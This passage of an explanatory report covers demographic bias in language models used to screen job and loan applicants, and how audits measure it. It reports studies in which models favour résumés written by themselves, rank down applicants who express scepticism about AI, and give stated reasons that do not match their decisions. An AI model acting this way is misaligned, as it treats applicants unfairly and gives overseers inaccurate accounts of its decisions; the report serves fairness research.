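Most of the change came with training on example answers. The later increases are uncertain because the intervals overlap so much. Part of the first increase may also come from the prompts, because the researchers gave the base model the opening of a story to continue and the later versions an instruction.

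The example answers contained 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this 7.7% surplus is too small to explain odds that more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the same data were mostly male, which should have pushed the model in the opposite direction. A few examples that explicitly discourage stereotypes could influence the model more than thousands of incidental pronouns, although nobody has tested this on OLMo 3.

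Post-training made women more common in the stories but did not remove the stereotypes about who does which job. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues found much the same with the older OLMo 7B. Across all versions of the model, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than one hundredth of those for an artist. For most occupations, the share of female characters in the final model's stories was higher than women's share of the job in American employment figures.

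When the prompt did specify gender, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied in content. Stories about women became slightly more varied after training on example answers, but by the later stages they were no more varied than the base model's. A model can therefore write about women more often and still describe them in a narrower range of ways than men.

### Explicit and implicit bias

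Wang and colleagues told the models each candidate's race, which an employer's software would rarely do. A résumé is more likely to reveal race through a proxy such as a name or dialect. Researchers call a model's bias explicit when it appears in response to a named group or a direct question about one, and implicit when the signal or the task is indirect. Psychologists use the same words to distinguish people's conscious and unconscious attitudes, but for language models the terms describe only how researchers test for the bias.

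Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that models can respond far more negatively to a dialect than to direct questions about the people who speak it. They gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 tweets in African American Language and in mainstream English, then compared the adjectives the models associated with the writers. In one version of the test, the paired tweets had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The models associated writers of African American Language with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

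Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American Language with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time and speakers of mainstream English 62.1% of the time.

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, suggests how the divergence arose. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with them rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt signalled the group only through dialect, the average moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers recognise open racism and train models to avoid it, while common sets of human feedback contain no examples that teach equal treatment of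 dialects. These models are old and may have differed in other ways, so the result is best treated as part of the problem's history.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a psychological test of word associations. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work, and asked it to write one of the names beside each word. The score is

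(share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1.

The association test's bias score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the model always reverses the stereotype. GPT-4 correctly declined to guess on 98% of the ambiguous questions in a standard test of explicit bias. But in the association test, GPT-4 and seven other models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes overall. In one trial, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight positive words and "black" beside all eight negative ones.

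Bai and colleagues also found bias in GPT-4's decisions. They had it write profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. The researchers designed these tasks to bring out implicit bias, so the results show that such bias can affect decisions, but not how often it does so in business.

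*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training reduced the model's agreement with explicit statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative words from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the association test, it increased the share of answers that made the same links from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. The choice of words mattered, because "black" and "white" are also names of colours. When the researchers replaced them with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share fell to 38.5%, which leans slightly against the stereotype.

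Sun and colleagues traced the difference to how the smaller Llama 3 8B represented the words. After post-training, it treated an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes apparently did not apply. When they altered its internal calculations to make the racial meaning clear, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Post-training therefore seems to work best when the model represents the racial meaning. This also makes a high score on the colour-word test weak evidence that a model will penalise a résumé with a Black applicant's name.

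### Tests of newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested how names and dialect affected the answers of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models read short texts and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was hireable. Replacing a white name with a Black one raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.1 percentage points on average, while replacing mainstream English with African American Language lowered it by 30.5 points. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models, and the dialect effect was statistically significant in 14.

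Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors look for most often, a lower rating for a Black name, and left the less visible one in place. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not compare models before and after post-training, and the dialect result rests on only 15 pairs of self-introductions. To test whether models simply mark down informal writing, as an employer might object, Hofmann and colleagues had given the older models Appalachian English and deliberately altered text. They found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

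Naming the group does not always reduce the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate tweets, both separately and in pairs, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models generally rated African American Language less favourably, and the gap widened when they rated tweets in pairs. Labelling each tweet's dialect widened the gap further for two models in the paired ratings, but narrowed it for two models in the separate ratings. These results may differ from the earlier ones because a dialect label is not a statement of race. The effect of comparison is more relevant to employers in practice, because software that ranks applicants against each other may produce more bias than software that scores them individually.

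Similar gaps appear for other groups. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced labels such as "old" or "Muslim" with details such as wrinkles or daily prayers, then asked questions that the text did not give enough information to answer. In models with downloadable weights, stereotyped answers were more than six times as common with the indirect details as with the labels. Caste produced the most bias and gender the least. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports no explicit bias in seven models, but most of them paired negative words with "transgender" in the association test, in English and Spanish.

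Some newer models show less bias when they write out their reasoning before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the association test on 15 stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.59 with reasoning turned off and 0.18 with it on. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not, but other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. A business that turns reasoning off to save time or money could therefore get more biased answers from the same model, so it should test the model with the settings it intends to use.

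## How the bias reaches business software

A language model's bias affects an applicant only through the software around the model. That software determines what text the model receives and what happens to its answer, so it can weaken a bias, pass it on or add another. Seven arrangements of model and software are common, and one product may combine several. The experiments below concern hiring, but a lender or insurer can use the same arrangements for loan files or claims.

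### Asking a general model for a verdict

In the simplest arrangement, a vendor's software sends each application to a general-purpose model, which returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. Most of the cues about group membership, such as names, pronouns, clubs and phrasing, come from the application, but the vendor's instructions can determine how much those cues affect the result.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, presenting the same applicant as a man and as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the applicant's qualifications and past jobs the same but changed the names, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as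 a senior human-resources expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

The researchers then separated the effect of the name from that of the wording, using 300 résumés and four models. With identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert. The stereotypically male wording raised it in every case. One line of a vendor's instructions can therefore change whether a name affects the estimate, and deleting names would not remove the effect of the wording. The full gap may overstate what most applicants face, because the researchers deliberately gave men and women stereotyped descriptions.

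Some products also show the recruiter a reason for each decision. Roy and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, so a sensible reason is poor evidence that the decision was sound.

### Ranking applicants by similarity

Search software can rank applicants without asking a model for a verdict. An embedding model converts the job posting and each résumé into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the texts. The software then calculates how similar each résumé's list is to the posting's and puts the closest matches at the top. The usual measure is cosine similarity. When every list has been scaled to a length of 1, it is the sum of the products of matching numbers:

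similarity = *r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *r* is the résumé and *d* is the job description. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. If the posting is (0.80, 0.60) and a résumé is (0.60, 0.80), their similarity is 0.96. Suppose a different name at the top moves the résumé to (0.58, 0.815). The similarity falls to about 0.953. If fifty other applicants score between those two values, the résumé drops fifty places.

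Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported the best-known test of this arrangement in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. It is now mainly of historical interest because it covers three older embedding models built on Mistral 7B. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and added names associated with Black women, Black men, white women and white men to the same résumés so that the groups were equally qualified. For each job description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés, then tested whether any group was over-represented. Each comparison had 27 tests, one for each model in each occupation.

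| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

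In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) wrote that résumés with Black men's names were "selected 0% of the time" compared with white men's. This is a percentage of tests, not of applicants. Some Black men did reach shortlists, but at a lower rate than white men in every test.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the gap among the 50 highest-ranked résumés when one of the three models compared white and Black men. The impact ratio averaged 0.763, equivalent to about 28 men from one group and 22 from the other, and fell below 0.8, a common warning level, in 55% of cases. Chance alone can produce similar figures. Drawing 50 people at random from two large, equal groups gives an average ratio of about 0.81 and a ratio below 0.8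 in roughly 48% of draws. That benchmark is approximate because each résumé was in the pool many times under different names, which should make chance imbalances smaller.

The direction of the bias depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo. The researchers chose this ratio to reflect the American population. When they switched to white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. At least part of the original result therefore came from how often the names appear in text rather than from an association with race. A model that marks down rare names will still disadvantage any group whose names are rarer online. The frequency counts were also imperfect, because the white women's names included May and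 Hope, which are everyday words as well.

Names had more influence when the résumé contained less other text. Reducing each résumé to a name and a job title raised the share of tests with a significant gender difference from 63% to 85%.

Small edits to a résumé can change how commercial embedding models rank it, without the models consistently favouring one group. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. Changing names to signal a different race or gender pushed an average of 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five, but changing to another name from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five. The favoured group also varied by model. Among the highest-ranked 10% of résumés, white women were the largest group for 48% of job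 postings with Cohere's model, while white men were the largest for 73% with Mistral's.

### Deciding from a summary

A recruiter with hundreds of applications may read a summary of each one instead of the full text. A language model writes the summary from the whole application, and a person or a second model uses it to make the decision. Bias can enter if the summaries omit different details or describe applicants differently depending on their group. Whoever makes the decision will not notice this without opening the original application.

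Seshadri and colleagues had six models summarise résumés under different names. They compared the summaries on measures such as positivity and reading ease, after checking that these measures reflected the preferences of human-resources staff. Changing the gender suggested by the name made almost no difference. Changing the race it suggested produced a significant difference in about 17% of statistical tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the most affected model, and in none for Cohere's Command-R. Each test compared averages over many summaries, so 17% is not the share of applicants who got a worse summary. The researchers' worst-case estimate, in which 20% of shortlisted candidates receive less favourable descriptions, seems to treat the share of tests as a share of applicants.

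For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The assessment usually stayed similar too, but occasionally changed a lot. For one applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama 3.1 8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and simply listed "staff management" under a Black man's.

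To see whether such changes affect decisions, the researchers had two models score applicants from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark. The table shows how often two applications that differed only in the applicant's name fell on opposite sides of the pass mark. Gemma wrote all the summaries.

| Text given to the scoring model | Scored by GPT-4o mini | Scored by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
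| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full four-sentence summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Scoring from the assessment sentence alone made decisions much less stable, while scoring from the full summary had smaller, mixed effects. Some racial groups consistently scored higher when the models read the original résumés, but these differences became negligible when the models read only the assessment sentence. An audit that compared group averages would therefore miss the instability, even though changing an applicant's name could still change the result.

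In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the assessment's wording, rerunning the model with the same name also changed it greatly, so most of this instability was not specific to names.

### Fine-tuning on past decisions

A company can fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. The examples might be past applications, each labeled with either the recruiter's decision or how well the person later did the job. The resulting model predicts the label for a new application.

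A model fine-tuned on a company's hiring decisions learns to imitate its recruiters, including their prejudices. It can do so even without names, because other details act as proxies. In the Brookings article, Wilson and Caliskan mention an Amazon recruiting tool that discriminated against graduates of women's colleges. The tool predates today's language models, so it illustrates the proxy problem but is not evidence of how strongly fine-tuning affects a modern model.

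A company has performance records only for the people it hired, which limits the use of job performance as a label, even though it seems fairer. Suppose the company's recruiters have always rejected anyone with a career gap of more than a year. Each year 100 such people apply, of whom 60 would have done the job well. The company's records contain 100 rejections and no performance reviews, so the model can't learn from them that any of these applicants were worth hiring. If the new software also rejects the next 100, the company will still have no performance data on such applicants when it retrains the model a year later.

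Unlike mistaken rejections, mistaken hires produce data the model can learn from. If the company hires ten people from a prestigious university and seven do badly, their reviews enter the next round of training data. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in screening, where a wrongly rejected applicant is lost for good but a wrongly accepted one takes up time at the next stage, when the employer may discover the mistake.

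Employee records can mislead even when a company has hired a few people from a group it usually rejects. If recruiters accepted only exceptional applicants with career gaps, those employees' reviews will make the whole group look better than it is. Similarly, a lender can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them or obtains records of how they repaid other lenders.

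### Adding company documents to the prompt

Software can also give a model information about a company without retraining the model. When a job application arrives, the software searches the company's files for relevant passages, such as the hiring policy or profiles of successful employees, and adds them to the prompt that asks the model to evaluate the application. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

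The documents that the software retrieves can introduce bias. If it retrieves profiles of the company's ten best salespeople and nine are men, the model may treat details common among those men as signs of a good applicant. A written policy can reduce bias, for example by requiring assessors to ignore career gaps.

The search may also introduce differences. It often relies on embeddings, so changing a name or the formatting could affect which passages the software finds. The software might then assess one applicant using a note on leadership potential and an equally qualified one using a list of minimum requirements. Seshadri and colleagues chose their four embedding models partly because they are popular for this kind of search. However, their experiment ranked résumés rather than company documents, so it shows that the search can be unstable but not how this affects the final decision.

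Some evidence suggests that extra context changes a model's bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. That finding concerns context in general rather than retrieved documents, but it suggests that a company's test results from a short prompt may not hold once its software adds several pages.

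### Models that judge other models' writing

Developers use existing models to filter web pages, write example answers and stand in for human raters. If one of those models favors a certain style, that bias can enter the training data of the next model. It can affect hiring more directly when applicants use a model to write their résumés and employers use one to grade them.

Xu and colleagues tested for this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Several models wrote a new version of the summary at the top of each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. The researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and calculated

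self-preference = (probability of choosing its own text) − (probability of choosing the other text).

On a measure of how strongly a model prefers its own text, where zero means no preference, the major models scored between 67% and 82%. A model that scores 82% chooses its own text 91% of the time. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

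These figures probably exaggerate the effect in practice. The models received only two summaries of the same person, without even a job posting, so only the presentation could decide the result. With real applicants, differences in qualifications would also affect the result.

Some of what is called "self-preference" may be a preference for the style that models have in common. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own text over other models'. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the choice of writing tool can matter regardless of the candidate's quality.

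*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that most of the models tested ranked an applicant's résumé lower when it expressed scepticism about AI, even though the sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking and accountability.

A preference for AI-written text would become a bias against a protected group if, for example, older applicants used AI writing tools less often than younger ones. Xu and colleagues compared sources of text rather than groups of people, so their results don't show whether this happens.

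### People who review the recommendation

Many employers have a person approve or reject the software's recommendation. The reviewer receives the applications along with a score or a list of recommended candidates. If the reviewer follows a biased list, the final decision can favor one group over another, and it will appear to be the reviewer's own.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how far such lists influence people. They recruited Americans online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. The qualified candidates were all men, and the résumés signalled race through names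 and membership of student and cultural organisations.

Participants first chose without any recommendation, then saw three sets of simulated AI recommendations: one balanced, one moderately biased and one completely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias to either match or reverse the preference for white candidates that the three older embedding models had shown in a simulation. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

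| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Recommends only non-white candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants followed the bias in both directions. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. When it was complete, they resisted slightly, but this made little difference. Participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant were still influenced in some conditions.

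The study's design made the recommendations easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could accept a recommendation without sacrificing quality. Participants also had to choose an unequal number of white and non-white candidates. Anyone who chose both recommended white candidates and any other qualified candidate would therefore have chosen a white majority. The 90.4% is the probability of a two-to-one split, not the share of interviews that went to white candidates.

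Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and correct such bias. The study's participants had little chance to identify it, since each saw only two biased sets of recommendations. A recruiter who reviews hundreds might notice a pattern, but might also have less time for each application. Most participants were not experienced recruiters, although hiring experience did not noticeably change the results. Better evidence will be hard to obtain. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" (*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

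The experiment gives employers good reason not to assume that a reviewer will remove a model's bias. It does not show whether a different form of review would work better.

### One application and three companies

Suppose a nurse with a two-year career gap applies to a hospital. The hospital uses recruitment software from a vendor that pays a developer for access to a large language model. The software adds the vendor's instructions to the nurse's résumé and sends both to the model, which returns a score of 6 out of 10. Because the vendor has set the cut-off at 7, the software labels the nurse "not recommended" and places the application on the fourth page of the recruiter's list. The recruiter fills every interview slot from the first two pages, so the nurse is not interviewed.

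No single company has all the information needed to explain this result. The table shows a typical division, though contracts vary.

| Company | What it can see | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and its training data, but not the hospital's decisions | The model's answers to invented applications |
| Software vendor | Its instructions, the cut-off and the scores, but not the model's training data | The whole product, using invented or past applications |
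| Hospital | Its applicants, the recommendations and the people it hires, but often not the vendor's instructions | Each group's selection rate, if applicants disclose their group, and paired applications, if the vendor allows them |

The developer could find that its model treats career gaps fairly under its own test instructions, but the vendor might instruct the model to reward continuous experience. The vendor could test its product with a cut-off of 5 and find no significant disparity, while the hospital's cut-off of 7 produces one. Roy and colleagues therefore argue that an organisation should test the complete system it intends to use, including its instructions, rules and form of output, rather than the model alone. In the Brookings article, Wilson and Caliskan note that independent auditors often can't get the access they need because many hiring systems are proprietary.

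The system can also change after the hospital has tested it. A developer may update a model without changing its name, or a vendor may switch to a cheaper one, and the hospital's screen would look the same. Differences between models suggest how much a switch could matter. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "yes" to men 1.92 percentage points more often than to women, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no measurable gap. The study compared separate models rather than updates to one product, so it does not show how often a routine update changes the bias.

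An update can change outcomes even if it treats every group alike. If the new model's scores are half a point lower on average, a cut-off of 7 will exclude people who would have passed before the update. The hospital would probably notice if the number of recommended applicants suddenly fell. If the number stayed the same but different people passed, it might not notice until it repeated its tests.

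## How bias in automated decisions is measured

A hospital can check its software for bias with a paired test, in which it submits invented applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. It can also compare how often real applicants from each group succeed. The results can disagree because a paired test isolates the effect of the signal, while success rates also reflect other differences between the groups' applications.

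### From actors to résumés

Social scientists developed paired tests to study human employers. In early versions, they sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes three weaknesses of this method: no two actors were identical, the actors knew what the study was about and could influence the result, and the cost kept samples small.

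In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They sent most employers four résumés, randomly giving two distinctively white names and two distinctively Black names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. An applicant with a white name therefore had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one call, compared with about 15 for an applicant with a Black name.

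For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, covering up to 125 jobs at each. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Because the researchers tested each company many times, they could also identify 23 individual companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false identifications to 5%. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average across several language models can hide opposite biases in the same way.

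An employer would notice if the same résumé arrived under two names, so experiments with employers used different résumés and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. A language model that processes each application in a separate request has no record of the previous one, so researchers can submit the same résumé under both names.

### A worked example

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers created 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, one white and one Black, and asked the model whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview.

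| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only for the white name | 953 |
| "Yes" only for the Black name | 443 |

The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes this as larger than the 1.6-point gap it reports for human employers. But Kline and colleagues' own headline figure for employers is 2.1 points, so the model and the employers were about equally biased by this measure.

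McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the gap. It uses only the 1,396 pairs with different answers, because the others contain no information about which name the model favoured. If names made no difference, these pairs would split about evenly, with 698 on each side. The test statistic is

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance as the explanation.

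The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions, it would rise to about 372 while the gap stayed at 2.12 points. It also assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job posting supplied four of them. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with random samples of whole postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

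### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a hospital interviews 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a disproportionate effect on a group. This is a rule of thumb, and a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, discussed in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how to assess the adverse impact of AI tools. The EEOC now plans to rescind its guidelines containing the rule, and the National Law Review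 gives January 2027 as the projected effective date.

GPT-3.5 Turbo passes the four-fifths rule easily. It answered "yes" for about 91% of all candidates, which means roughly 92% of those with white names and 90% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is about 0.98. More generally, if *h* is the higher selection rate in per cent, a gap of 2.12 points passes whenever

(*h* − 2.12) ÷ *h* ≥ 0.8, which is the same as *h* ≥ 10.6.

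The same gap therefore passes the rule at a selection rate of 11% and fails it at 10%. The two field experiments show how much the overall rate matters, although the rule applies to one employer's hiring rather than to a sample of many employers.

| Experiment | Rate for white names | Rate for Black names | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 points | 0.67 |
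| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 92% | about 90% | 2.12 points | about 0.98 |

An impact ratio can also make a difference look small when most applicants succeed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about 8% of candidates with white names and 10% of those with Black names, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

The four-fifths rule takes no account of sample size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* shows that it can produce large errors in both directions. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1. If another employer accepts 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, although chance would almost never produce such a large gap. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing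 Large Language Models* describes a study in which impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers turned to paired tests, which were precise enough to detect differences of a few percentage points.

### What each measure can detect

A paired test shows whether a signal of group membership changes the decision, so it is most useful for detecting disparate treatment. An investigation of disparate impact can start with the impact ratio, which shows whether groups succeed at different rates, whatever the reason.

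Suppose the hospital's software rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and accepts everyone else. If 10% of the men and 30% of the women have such a gap, it accepts 90% of the men and 70% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. A paired test that changes only the names finds no difference, because the software doesn't use names.

A model can also be biased when its impact ratio is 1. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a model could mark every woman down for her name and still accept both groups at the same rate. Only the paired test would find this bias. An employer that runs one of these tests and finds nothing has therefore ruled out only some kinds of bias.

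Calculating an impact ratio for real applicants also requires knowing each applicant's group. Many employers lack this information because their forms do not ask for it or applicants decline to give it. Employers that have it may still lack records for the stage at which the software made its recommendation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), employers generally do not have to keep such information for individual steps if the hiring process as a whole has no adverse impact. *The Big Ten*, from the law firm Constangy, notes that the EEOC also proposes to rescind related record-keeping requirements.

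Nobody could have calculated selection rates from the reports on workers' race, ethnicity and sex that the EEOC required from large companies, because they covered employees rather than applicants. The EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop requiring those reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). A paired test does not need applicants' demographic data because the tester assigns the names.

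### An audit of five recent models

How researchers conduct a paired test can affect the result as much as the names do. A benchmark by Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) later tested whether the same reversal occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.

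Researchers combined each of 12 applications for each kind of decision with 40 full names, chosen to suggest a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. With this design, no single request looked like a test of racial bias.

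The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three decisions and three answer formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's. With 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant differences, so they applied a standard correction for multiple tests. None of the 36 differences remained significant, and the reversal did not appear.

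The table gives the results for Black and white names in hiring. Positive figures mean that Black names were favoured. The last column gives the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Format | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 | 0.064 points |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 | 0.47 percentage points |
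| Rank among four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 | 0.25 positions |
| Rank among four, with extra data | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 | 0.074 positions |

These results are good evidence that names had no large effect on the models' ratings, but they do not rule out a small one. Black names received slightly higher ratings in both hiring and lending, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that this difference could be a small, real advantage.

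The ranking tests were less sensitive. The largest ranking penalty in Lukk's benchmark was 0.067 positions, against Asian names. With the extra data they collected after seeing the first results, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a difference of that size between Black and white names in hiring. They could not rule it out in lending or triage, where the detection limits were 0.132 and 0.232 positions.

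Combining the models also limits what the audit could detect. If all five had GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points in yes-or-no hiring decisions, the test would almost certainly have detected it. If only one had that gap and the other four had none, the average gap would be 0.42 points, just below the detection limit.

The researchers tested whether their method could detect bias by planting artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The method therefore detects moderate and large biases, but does not reliably detect biases as small as those in dispute. Few audits include such a check, and without one, a finding of no bias may only mean that the test was too weak.

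### When a model recognises the test

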